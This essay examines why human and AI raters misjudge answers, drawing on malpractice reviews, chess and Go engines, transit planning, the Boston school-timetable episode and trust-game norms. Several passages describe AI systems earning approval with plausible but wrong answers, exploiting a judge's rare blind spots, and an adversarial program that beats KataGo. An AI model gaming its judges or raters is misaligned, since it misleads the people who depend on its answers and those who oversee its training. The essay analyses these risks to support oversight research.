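Although experts disagree so much and are open to bias, malpractice cases usually end as a physician reviewing them would expect. Studdert and colleagues compared the outcomes of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers with physicians' judgements about whether an error had caused an injury. In 73% of the 1,441 claims with a clear judgement, the claimant was paid if the reviewer had found such an error and not paid otherwise. The chance of payment rose steadily with the reviewer's confidence, from 19% when she saw little or no evidence of an error to 84% when she was virtually certain of one.

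The 73% needs the same correction for chance as the agreement between doctors. Since reviewers found errors in 62% of these claims and insurers or courts awarded payment in 56%, their decisions would have matched about 51% of the time by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.45. The true kappa may be lower, because the files showed how each claim had ended. Studdert and colleagues told the reviewers to ignore the outcome, but a large payment may have made an error look more likely.

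The result also mostly reflects negotiation, since only 15% of the claims went to a verdict. Insurers and lawyers settled or dropped the rest, often after examining the evidence for years. In the claims that reached a verdict, patients won 43% of those in which the reviewer had found an error and 9% of those in which she hadn't.

Peters reviewed decades of research on juries and found a similar pattern. When physician reviewers think a patient should win, the jury agrees only about half the time. When they think the patient should lose, the jury finds for the patient in 10–20% of cases. Peters argues that juries handle weak claims well, because physicians disagree with each other more often than that, in 25–30% of cases. He thinks jurors lean towards doctors because doctors have better lawyers and experts, because the public distrusts patients who sue, and because jurors who can't choose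 between two experts give the doctor the benefit of the doubt. The need to establish every step of the claim may also contribute, as it did for the rater who was right about each step 80% of the time.

None of this shows that laypeople can give good direct answers about malpractice, because jurors have help. They hear experts on both sides question each other's claims, a judge explains the law to them, and they have a rule to find for the doctor when they don't know. A rater comparing two replies usually has no expert and no such rule, so she may guess.

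### Judging medical advice from an AI

Raters who don't know a field still notice things like how complete and confident a reply sounds. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people without medical training to judge answers to patients' questions. Doctors on a health website had written some of the answers, and an AI model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into more and less accurate ones. The participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the less accurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice.

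If a developer used such ratings for training, the reward model would learn to give high scores to whatever made the inaccurate answers convincing. The study used an old AI model. Newer models make fewer medical mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder for a layperson to spot.

Developers can also use AI models as judges, which is cheaper than hiring doctors. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a test of four AI models on medical questions that leave out necessary information. A safe reply admits the uncertainty instead of committing to an answer. The models failed to do this in roughly 1 in 12 to 1 in 3 cases, depending on the model, the type of question and the judge. The AI judges were more lenient than the clinicians who checked a sample, crediting replies with appropriate uncertainty more often.

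The results also depended on which AI model judged the replies. On open-ended questions, GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety when it was the judge, but near the bottom when models from other companies were. If the developer had used only GPT-5.5 as judge, she would have seen no sign of a problem.

### Questions that no single reviewer can answer

Hiring a doctor to judge the man's case would fix some of the rater's mistakes, but the doctor may know little about causation in law or the use of guidelines. Irving and Askell expected some questions to need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. In breast pathology, for example, Rakha and colleagues describe how hard it is to distinguish atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth of cells in the milk ducts, from a low-grade form of very early cancer. The disease changes gradually, but the pathologist has to choose one diagnosis or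 the other.

Suppose a pathologist reports the milder condition and the patient later develops invasive cancer. To decide whether this was malpractice, somebody has to judge several things:

- A breast pathologist has to say whether the diagnosis was reasonable based on the tissue available at the time.
- A radiologist has to say whether the scans should have prompted the pathologist to ask for more tissue.
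- A cancer specialist has to say whether earlier treatment would have helped, since the biology of some tumours makes the outcome much the same either way.
- A lawyer has to say what standard applies and how strong the evidence of causation must be.

A developer could give each specialist her own part of the question and combine the answers. This is better than asking one person to judge everything, but the parts aren't fully separate. Whether the diagnosis was reasonable depends partly on what the scans showed, so the pathologist has to rely on the radiologist's opinion of the scans or form her own.

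More expertise can even make a reviewer worse at judging negligence. The legal standard is what a reasonably competent pathologist would have done under the same conditions. Rakha and colleagues warn that a leading specialist, who often has extra tissue samples and knows how the disease progressed, may expect too much of an ordinary pathologist with a heavy workload. She may therefore misjudge whether the pathologist was negligent even if her own diagnosis is correct.

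Irving and Askell also considered questions that need more expertise than any human has, which could arise if AI systems become advanced enough. A system trained on people's approval might then give plausible answers containing mistakes that no reviewer can see. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because its training would have given it no idea of truth apart from the answers people prefer. In the test with missing information, clinicians could judge the same replies as the AI judges, which is how researchers found that the AI judges were too lenient. Researchers would have no such check on a question that no clinician understands.

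## What goes wrong when the question is too large to think through?

A chess player who overlooks a winning move usually knows every rule and can see every piece, but she can't follow enough of the consequences before she has to move. Her mistake differs from a rater's mistake about blood clots, which a doctor can correct in one sentence by supplying a missing fact. Chess, Go and transit design, the three examples in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, are all difficult because there are too many consequences to follow.

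We can separate ignorance from limited capacity by imagining that the person is given every relevant fact except the answer. She lacked knowledge if she would then answer correctly, and capacity if she would still go wrong because she has too little time, memory or concentration.

### Why a best move exists

In a much smaller game than chess, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one, two or three counters takes them all and wins. A player facing four loses, because whatever she takes leaves her opponent with one, two or three. A player facing five, six or seven should therefore leave four. By the same reasoning, a player facing eight loses against good play, and a player facing ten should take two.

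The same method works for any two-player game that has to end, if the players take turns and nothing is hidden or left to chance. You label each final position a win, a loss or a draw, then label the positions one move earlier, and continue back to the start. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo made an early version of this argument about chess in 1913. Chess has to end because the rules impose a draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. So the player to move always has at least one best move, even if nobody knows which it is.

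Finding it is much harder. In chess, White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 ways to begin. After two moves each there are 197,281 ways, and after three moves each about 119 million. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about $10^{120}$ possible games of typical length. A computer checking a billion billion games every second since the Big Bang would have finished about $4 \times 10^{35}$ of them. In Go, where players place stones on a grid to surround territory, a player typically has about 250 moves to choose from, compared with about 35 in chess.

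### What solved endgames show about experts

By working backwards from the end of the game, computers have labelled every chess position with up to seven pieces as a win, loss or draw. We can therefore compare experts' judgements of these positions with the correct answers.

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson solved the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Textbooks listed this as a win for the queen, and Thompson's results showed that the side with the queen never needs more than 31 moves to win. Walter Browne, one of the best players in the United States, bet that he could beat Thompson's program from one of the hardest positions. He failed to win within the 50 moves the rules then allowed, partly because the program defended in ways no human opponent would have tried. He studied the endgame, tried again, and won on the fiftieth move.

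Browne knew the rules and the correct verdict before his first attempt, but he couldn't work out the moves at the board. Studying gave him patterns to recognise, so he had less to calculate, though his capacity for calculation didn't increase. Knowledge can therefore make up for limited capacity, at least on questions similar to those a person has studied.

Experts have also agreed on a wrong answer. For more than a century, chess books taught that a player with a king and a knight could usually draw against a king and two bishops by reaching a certain defensive position. In 1983, Thompson's computations showed that the player with the bishops nearly always wins, though it can take up to 66 moves. A survey of grandmasters before then would have produced a clear majority for the wrong answer, no matter how many were asked.

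### How experts read move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long believed that playing there so early gives the opponent too much territory along the side.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) notes that AlphaGo's move surprised both the commentators and Lee. One of the English-language commentators, a leading professional, called it very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game and the match, and players now regard the move as brilliant.

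According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. It could make this estimate because its developers had trained part of it to predict human moves. A program that only imitated people would almost never have played the move. AlphaGo played it because it also searched through possible continuations and estimated who would win.

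A Go program trained on which of two moves professionals preferred would probably have learned to avoid moves like this one. But a single move is weak evidence about professional judgement in general, especially since people might not remember it if AlphaGo had lost.

### Did professionals improve after AlphaGo?

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues measured the quality of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, to simulate 10,000 continuations for each decision. They compared the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the program's best move.

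The quality of play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, but it rose sharply once strong programs became available. About 40% of the moves in the study matched the program's choice.

Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, a move that started a new sequence scored about 0.61 lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves, but afterwards the gap was about 0.09. Professionals had apparently been right to be wary of their own new ideas, which were usually a little worse than the traditional moves, and the programs helped them find better ones.

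Memorising the programs' moves doesn't fully explain the improvement. Players' moves also got better when they differed from the program's choice, and when they were replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's choice. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game in the data contained.

Comparing play before and after 2016 can't rule out other causes. *Computers and chess masters* describes a stronger test by Shin and colleagues, who studied Go players in the South Korean army who had no access to the new programs. These players didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

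This complicates the distinction between knowledge and capacity. Professionals improved in 2017 without their brains becoming more powerful, so part of what had held them back was a lack of knowledge. But nobody had that knowledge, and finding it took a program that could search far more positions than people can.

### Teaching ideas from AlphaZero to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to teach people such knowledge directly, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They searched its internal calculations for patterns behind its plans, kept those that helped a weaker version of the program, and discarded those that seemed just as well represented in human games. They then chose positions that illustrated each remaining pattern.

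Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve some of these positions. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, without any explanation in words, and tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions (25%) before studying its moves and 24 of 51 (47%) afterward. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

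Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They had only four participants and no group that skipped the lesson. The later positions may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for odd moves. The low initial scores are also weak evidence of how often grandmasters go wrong in ordinary games, because the researchers chose positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

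One of the positions shows why such moves are hard to judge. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, though the detour looks pointless. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

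A judge who sees only the first move has no obvious reason to prefer the detour. If somebody pointed out the pawn, she would have much less searching to do. Irving and Askell hope that arguments could help people with large questions in roughly the same way.

### A stronger judge can still be wrong

After losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, the top-ranked player Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The program that beat him hadn't reached that truth either, since a few months later it lost 89–11 to its successor, AlphaGo Zero, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

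*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. The Elo formula predicts that a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

That prediction can fail badly if somebody looks for a program's weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, and reported in 2023 that it won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Its main strategy was to let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, and then slowly surround the stones KataGo had used to do so. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save them. Human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

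Shin and colleagues used KataGo to judge professionals' moves, but this flaw probably doesn't matter much for their results, because professional games rarely produce such positions. It matters more if a developer uses a strong program as the judge in training, because a judge that is right about nearly all ordinary cases can still be wrong about the unusual ones that a system finds as it learns to get the judge's approval.

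### Choosing ten bus routes

Transit design combines a similar problem of size with disagreement about what the network is for. Imagine that a city has 30 candidate bus routes and enough money to run ten. The number of possible networks is

$$\binom{30}{10} = \frac{30!}{10! \times 20!} = 30{,}045{,}015$$

A planner who spent one minute on each would need about 57 years without sleep, or about 250 years of eight-hour working days.

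The value of a route depends on which others the city runs, so scoring the 30 routes separately and keeping the top ten may not give the best set. Two routes to the hospital may each look excellent, but a city that runs one gains little from the other. A route with few passengers of its own may be worth keeping because it connects two busy ones.

A computer that evaluated a thousand networks a second would finish in a little over eight hours. But if each chosen route could run every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, there would be 59,049 timetables for every network and about 1.8 trillion plans in all, which the computer would need about 56 years to evaluate. Planners use search methods that find good plans quickly without checking every one, so they often can't be sure they have found the best.

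Raters usually have an easier task than planners, because they only have to say which of two plans is better. But to compare two transit plans, they still have to predict how thousands of people would travel under each. Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent a few seconds comparing two video clips. A rater who compared two transit plans that quickly would be judging little more than how the maps looked.

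### The shortcut that slows everyone down

The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can make every journey longer. In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each takes 45 minutes however many people use it.

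With only these roads, half the drivers take each route. Each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so every journey takes 65 minutes. The city then proposes a new link from A to B, so short that it takes almost no time to drive.

Each driver has a good reason to approve. If she alone used the link, she could take both narrow roads and arrive in about 40 minutes. But the other drivers can do the same. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, while a wide one always takes 45. So everybody ends up taking both narrow roads.

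| Route | Without the link | With the link, once everyone uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Through A only | 20 + 45 = 65 minutes | 40 + 45 = 85 minutes |
| Through B only | 45 + 20 = 65 minutes | 45 + 40 = 85 minutes |
| Through A, the link and B | not possible | 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes |

Every journey now takes 15 minutes longer. No driver can save time by going back to her old route, because that would take 85 minutes. All the drivers would be better off if the city closed the link.

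If the city asked all 4,000 drivers whether to build the link, they might all say yes. They all want shorter journeys, and they may know exactly how long each road takes. But each imagines the link with traffic as it is now, so they all make the same mistake, and a larger survey wouldn't correct it.

A rule such as "new roads make traffic worse" wouldn't help either, because the effect of a new road depends on the number of drivers. With 2,000 drivers, the link would cut the journey from 55 minutes to 40. It would lengthen the journey only with more than 3,000. A patient rater could work this out on paper for four roads and one link, but not for a city with thousands of junctions.

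### What a perfect search leaves open

Even if a computer could check every possible bus network and predict its effects without error, the city would still have to decide what it wanted from its buses. The transit consultant Jarrett Walker describes a common conflict between ridership and coverage. Frequent buses on a few busy streets attract the most passengers, but a city that wants a stop near every home has to send some buses to districts where few people will use them.

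Take a city of 300,000 people and two plans with the same budget:

| Plan | Daily riders | Residents within walking distance of a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 50,000 | 255,000 |
| Spread out | 35,000 | 294,000 |

The concentrated plan attracts 15,000 more daily riders, while the spread-out plan brings 39,000 more residents within reach of a bus. The spread-out plan is better only if bringing 2.6 residents within reach is worth at least as much as gaining one daily rider. More computing power can rule out plans that do worse on both counts and find the best plan for any exchange rate the city chooses between residents and riders, but it can't determine what that rate should be.

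As with the two smokers, we can't tell from a rater's verdict alone whether it rests on a mistaken forecast of ridership or on how much she cares about people in remote districts.

### The Boston timetable

Boston ran into this difficulty in 2017, when it tried to change its school hours. As Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, many school districts spread their start times across the morning so that one bus can serve several schools. Changing one school's start time can therefore affect the buses of many others. With 125 schools and three possible start times for each, there would be about $4 \times 10^{59}$ timetables.

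Bertsimas and colleagues, then at MIT, developed an algorithm to choose school start times. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the goals included getting young children home before dark, supporting pupils with special needs, lowering costs and making the timetable fairer. The district also wanted high schools to start later, because early starts are bad for teenagers' sleep and health. It expected to save up to $15 million a year.

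WBUR (2017), a Boston radio station, reported that the plan gave 105 of the 125 schools new hours. Most high schools would start after 8 a.m., but some schools for younger children would start as early as 7:15. Metro's *boston public schools will not implement new school start times* reports that many families learned their children would start two hours earlier. Parents protested that they would have to rearrange their work and pay for more afternoon childcare. Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December. He wrote in a letter, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the new hours disrupted families more than the district had intended.

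The algorithm had found a timetable that served the goals it was given, but as The Regulatory Review points out, officials had ranked those goals above keeping changes small. They had asked the public at length, in general terms, what it wanted from buses and school hours, but gave people almost no chance to explore the model or adjust its trade-offs.

Boston's process roughly resembles the plan to learn values by asking questions. The city asked people what they valued, turned the answers into goals, and had a computer find a timetable that met them. Many people rejected the result when they saw it. A parent can sincerely support later starts for teenagers without having thought about what a 7:15 start would mean for her six-year-old. She needs to know which of the many possible timetables would follow from her answer, and she can't work that out herself.

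Fairness was also harder to define than it had seemed. WGBH's *parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reports that 10% of white pupils started before 8 a.m. under the old timetable, compared with 31% of black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. Under the new timetable, just under half of the elementary pupils in each group would have started that early. This would have removed the gap between the groups by giving every group more early starts. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, objected that the plan would disproportionately harm families of colour. A district could instead try to spread the disruption equally, or give the most convenient hours to the families who need them most.

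The protests don't prove that the plan was worse than the old timetable. Parents who stood to lose had a strong reason to protest, while those who stood to gain may not have noticed or may have stayed home. The Boston Teachers Union welcomed the withdrawal but acknowledged that it would disappoint many families who had looked forward to later high school starts. The Regulatory Review suggests that rerunning the algorithm with more weight on stability might have won more support, but also that too many families might have rejected any such change.

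### Showing people the options

San Francisco later tried a different approach. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin describe tools they built to let officials explore many good timetables and see what each would cost. In 2021 the district changed the hours of all 133 of its schools, which saved more than $5 million a year in transport. A majority of the roughly 27,000 parents and staff surveyed in 2022 approved of the changes, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher.

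This is encouraging, but it isn't a controlled comparison with Boston. A new California law requiring later starts also gave San Francisco a reason to change its timetable, as UVA Darden, the business school at Delarue's university, notes. And people may accept a timetable more readily after living with it for a year, even if a better one was available.

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested the value of going back and forth under more controlled conditions. It used a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three start times, which still allows 59,049 timetables. One AI system proposed timetables and another played a parent, principal or official. The second system had a hidden formula that scored every timetable, but it described that person's wishes in ordinary language.

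The first system found the highest-scoring timetable 65% of the time when it and the simulated stakeholder could keep talking, but only 17% of the time after a single exchange, even when the stakeholder tried to mention everything relevant at the start. It seems hard to describe what one wants from a large set of options before seeing some of them.

These stakeholders were not people, though, and their hidden formulas guaranteed that a right answer existed. A real parent might construct her preferences during the conversation. If so, different proposals might lead her to a different timetable, and no formula would show which suited her better.

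### How far does the comparison with chess go?

Unlike value questions, chess has a fixed goal. Both players agree on what checkmate is, and nobody has to weigh a win against a beautiful game. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to tell whether a new idea works there than in science or medicine. It is harder still with value questions, because people can disagree about what "works" means.

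This objection implies that unlimited thinking time would not always be enough. It would be enough in chess, because a person could work backwards from the end of the game and label every position. In transit design, it would give her a complete list of the best networks for every possible balance between riders and coverage. But like SuperReasoner with the cake and the fruit, she might still have no way to decide how much coverage to give up for more riders.

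But most practical value questions have a part that does resemble chess. Once people agree that they want shorter journeys, the question of whether a new road will shorten them has a right answer, and they can all get it wrong. A developer could let a computer work on that part and ask raters to choose between the predicted results. The raters would then compare 15,000 riders with 39,000 residents instead of comparing two maps. Boston's experience suggests that the list of predicted results has to be long, since officials may leave out something that turns out to matter a great deal, such as the disruption to families.

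The two parts also differ in how people can check a surprising answer. Commentators who doubted move 37 could watch the rest of the game. If an AI system advises a city to close a popular road, the city can close it for a month and measure the traffic. But if the system advises the city to cancel a village's only bus and run other buses more often, a trial would show how many people gained and lost, and by how much, but not whether the village should lose its bus.

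## When does the right answer depend on the community?

A visitor should tip a waiter in New York but not in Tokyo, because people in the two cities expect different things of diners. Irving and Askell's fourth reason for doubting direct answers concerns questions like whether to tip, where the right answer depends on the community. They illustrate it with the trust game.

### The rules of the trust game

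In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) designed the game to test whether people trust strangers when they can't rely on reputation, contracts or threats. The investor and the trustee each start with $10 and never learn who the other is. The investor can send the trustee any part of her $10, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. The trustee then chooses how much to return, and the game ends.

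A trustee who cares only about money will keep everything, and an investor who expects this will send nothing, so each goes home with $10. If the investor sends everything, the two have $40 between them, but the trustee decides how to divide it.

In the example from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, some communities expect a trustee to give back no less than "half of the money handed over by the investor". If the investor hands over $10, half of it is $5. But the trustee receives $30, and someone could easily take "half" to mean half of that, which is $15. Other rules are possible too:

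| Rule for the trustee | Amount returned | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $0 | $0 | $40 |
| Return half of what the investor sent | $5 | $5 | $35 |
| Return what the investor sent | $10 | $10 | $30 |
| Return half of what arrived | $15 | $15 | $25 |
| Make both players equally well off | $20 | $20 | $20 |

An investor who gets $5 back has lost half her money, while one who gets $15 back has made a profit. Two people who both answer "half" can mean amounts that differ by $10, just as two raters who both prefer the more "helpful" reply may mean different things by "helpful".

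### What trustees do and what they should do

In the first experiment, 28 of the 32 investors sent more than $1. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary on a teaching website, 12 of their 28 trustees returned $1 or nothing. Another 12 returned more than the investor had sent, though *Reciprocal Motives* puts this number at 11. The five investors who sent all $10 got back an average of $10.20, while investors overall lost an average of about 50 cents.

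If asked how much most trustees return, these players could not have given one amount. Many trustees kept nearly everything and about as many shared the gain, so the average describes neither group well.

Asking "How much *should* a trustee return?" might have produced much more agreement. Psychologists call what most people in a community do a "descriptive norm" and what people there think one should do an "injunctive norm". The two often differ. On a dirty street, most people may drop litter while nearly all of them think it is wrong. A trustee who keeps the whole $30 may likewise agree that he ought to have returned half. Irving and Askell want the answer to the "should" question, but the 1995 results show only what the trustees did.

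The descriptive norm can also change when people learn about it. Berg and colleagues ran the game again with 28 new pairs, who first read a report of what the earlier players had done. Only 6 of the 24 trustees whose investors sent more than $1 returned $1 or nothing, although the report could have given them an excuse to keep the money by showing that many others had. Investors gained an average of $1.10. The difference in returns between the two games was significant only at the 10% level, so it could easily be due to chance. But if it is real, telling a community what its members do may change what they do.

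### How much do returns vary from place to place?

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 versions of the experiment, covering more than 23,000 participants. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the analysis, covers 84 experiments from 29 countries and gives more detail on returns. On average, trustees returned 37% of the money they received, but the averages for individual experiments ranged from 17% to 56%. For a trustee who receives $30, that is about $5 to $17, and the two readings of "half" lie near opposite ends of this range.

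Johnson and Mislin estimated that differences in how researchers ran the experiment, rather than in culture, accounted for about 30% of the variation in returns. Trustees returned a smaller share if they were students, for example, or if the experimenter doubled the money instead of tripling it. If a study compares students in one country with villagers in another, any difference in returns may therefore be due as much to the use of students as to the countries.

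Johnson and Mislin also found that trustees returned less in countries with more income inequality or more ethnic diversity. Where either was one standard deviation higher, trustees returned about a third of a standard deviation less, or roughly $1 out of $30. They had only averages for each experiment, so they couldn't tell whether this reflected a country's culture or the particular people who took part.

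In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) avoided many of these problems by giving the same game to 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Britain and the United States, with samples chosen to resemble each country's adult population. The amounts that trustees returned differed only modestly between countries, and most of the difference came from Japanese trustees returning less. Country explained only 1–2% of the variation in how much investors sent. Because all six countries are rich democracies, Kovacs and colleagues expect that a more diverse set would show larger differences.

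Comparisons like these depend on which money the researchers count as available to return. Kovacs and colleagues report that trustees returned 34% of the available money on average, and note that this is close to Johnson and Mislin's 37%. But they count the trustee's own starting money as available, while *Cultures of Kindness* counts only the tripled money. When investors in the Kovacs study sent 5 units, trustees returned 37% of the 25 they then had, or about 9 units, which is 62% of the 15 they had received. *Prosocial Behavior and Subjective Insecurity in Violent Contexts*, a set of field experiments, reports returns of 64% of the tripled money and describes this as outside the usual range of 30–40%. Trustees in those experiments could also return some of their own starting money, so their apparent generosity may be largely due to the rules.

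The participants in the six-country study were good at guessing what others would do. On average, they expected to get back 9 units after sending 5, almost exactly what trustees returned. But the trustees' answers again fell into two clusters. One was around returning 5 units, which leaves the investor with what she started with, and the other was around returning 10, which leaves both players equally well off. This suggests that some trustees in each country follow one rule and some follow another, so knowing only that a trustee is Italian isn't enough to tell which rule he follows.

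All these studies measure what trustees return. They show that behaviour varies between groups, but are only indirect evidence that views about what a trustee *should* return also vary.

### Measuring what people think one should do

Irving and Askell suggest asking people who have already played. This is simple, but a player who says that a trustee should return $15 doesn't have to pay anyone $15, so she may give an answer that makes her look generous. Her answer may also depend on her role, because former investors have lost money to selfish trustees and may demand more than former trustees do.

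In 2013, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a method that gives people a reason to set their own opinions aside. Participants read about a person who has to divide money with a stranger, and rate each possible choice from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money if their rating matches the most common rating among the other participants.

Suppose a woman thinks it is acceptable for a trustee to keep everything, but knows that most people would call this shameful. If she rates it "appropriate", she will probably lose the payment. She does best by giving the rating she expects from others, who are trying to do the same. A shared norm gives them all an obvious answer to settle on.

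Krupka and Weber used this method to compare two situations with the same possible results. In one, a person starts with $10 and can give some of it to a stranger who has nothing. In the other, both start with $5, and the person can give money or take it. The person can finish with all $10 in either situation, by giving nothing in the first or by taking the stranger's $5 in the second. Participants rated taking the $5 as less appropriate than giving nothing. The ratings helped predict how other people divided real money, which suggests that the method measures something people care about.

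Cristina Bicchieri, Erte Xiao and Ryan Muldoon used expected punishment to identify norms in the trust game. In a 2011 survey that paid participants for accuracy, they asked whether most people would punish an investor who sent nothing, and whether they would punish a trustee who returned nothing. Most participants expected people to punish the trustee but not the investor, even when the two players were friends. The researchers concluded that repaying trust is a norm but trusting isn't.

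Together with the trustees' behaviour in 1995, this supports Irving and Askell's distinction. Many people keep the money, although people generally expect others to disapprove. But even if we know that people would punish a trustee who returns nothing, we don't know whether he should return $5 or $15. A researcher would need to ask people in the community concerned about each amount.

### When members misjudge their own norm

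People can be wrong about what their neighbours think. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott showed this in a study of about 500 young married men in Riyadh, published in 2020. When the study was done, Saudi husbands usually had the final say over whether their wives took a job. In private, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed, even though many were their neighbours.

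The researchers then told half of the men, chosen at random, how many others had agreed. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Months later, the wives of the men who were told were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

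Some men may have told the researchers what they thought foreigners wanted to hear. To check this, the researchers also asked each man only how many statements on a list he agreed with, which hid his answer to any one statement. This method too indicated that a large majority supported women working.

Mistakes of this kind are a problem for Krupka and Weber's method. For example, 87 of the 100 men in a town might think that women should be free to work, while 60 of the 100 believe that most of the others disapprove. A researcher who asks the men for their own views would find 87 in favour. If she instead pays them to match the most common answer, 60 would say that it is inappropriate for women to work, and those 60 would earn the payment.

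Both results are accurate, but they measure different things. The first is what the men think is right, and the second is what they think others will tolerate, which may be a better guide to how they behave. A developer may need the second result to predict whether a man will let his wife apply for a job. To find out what the town's men think he *should* do, the developer needs the first, and can get it only by asking them privately about their own views.

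### Three attempts to fit AI to communities

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tests whether AI models can learn the standards of particular communities. It uses Reddit, a website divided into thousands of forums called subreddits, where users vote comments up or down. Lin and Wei built 12,149 test items from 6,919 subreddits and tried them on 17 models. In the simplest task, a model read a description of a subreddit and a post from it, then chose the comment that its users had preferred from about four.

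The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Models did worse on small subreddits than on popular ones, and better when given the original conversations instead of a summary of the community's views. The models included GPT-4o and Grok-4 but none released in 2026, so newer ones may score higher.

In a different task, models had to work out which community had produced a given pattern of preferences. GPT-4o picked the right subreddit from a list of candidates 84% of the time, compared with 39% on the first task. So a model may recognise a group from its opinions and still be bad at predicting which comment the group will like.

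Some of the models' apparent mistakes may come from flaws in the answer key. Reddit discloses only the difference between a comment's upvotes and downvotes, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the rest. Within one discussion, a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes gets the same estimate as one with 100 and 95, although voters split almost evenly on the second. A comment may also gain votes for being funny or early, and users who don't vote don't affect the result.

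Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, developed a way to train a model on a community's past conversations without asking anyone to compare replies. They begin by converting every message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar content lie close together. For a new post, they find the $k$ most similar past posts and the replies to them that the community accepted. They then score a possible reply $x$ by how close it is to those accepted replies $x_1, \dots, x_k$:

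$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-d(x,\,x_j)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two replies, and $\sigma$ determines how quickly the score falls with distance. An identical reply contributes 1 to the sum, a reply at distance $\sigma$ contributes 0.61, and one at distance $3\sigma$ contributes 0.01. Training then proceeds as usual, except that the higher-scoring of two replies is treated as the one a rater would have preferred.

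Gerard and Volkova first checked the scores against users' votes in five subreddits with different rules, including forums for history questions and legal advice. Users tended to prefer the replies with higher scores. The researchers then trained models for communities where collecting comparisons would be difficult or harmful, such as support groups for people with eating disorders and Russian-language forums that document war. Human annotators, experts and AI judges preferred these models' replies to those from models trained or prompted in more ordinary ways.

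The formula gives higher scores to typical replies. If there are four accepted replies, a new reply at a distance of $\sigma$ from all four scores 0.61, while one that is identical to one of them but $3\sigma$ from the other three scores about 0.26. An unusual reply would score badly even if members would have loved it, just as a program that only imitated professionals would almost never have played AlphaGo's move 37.

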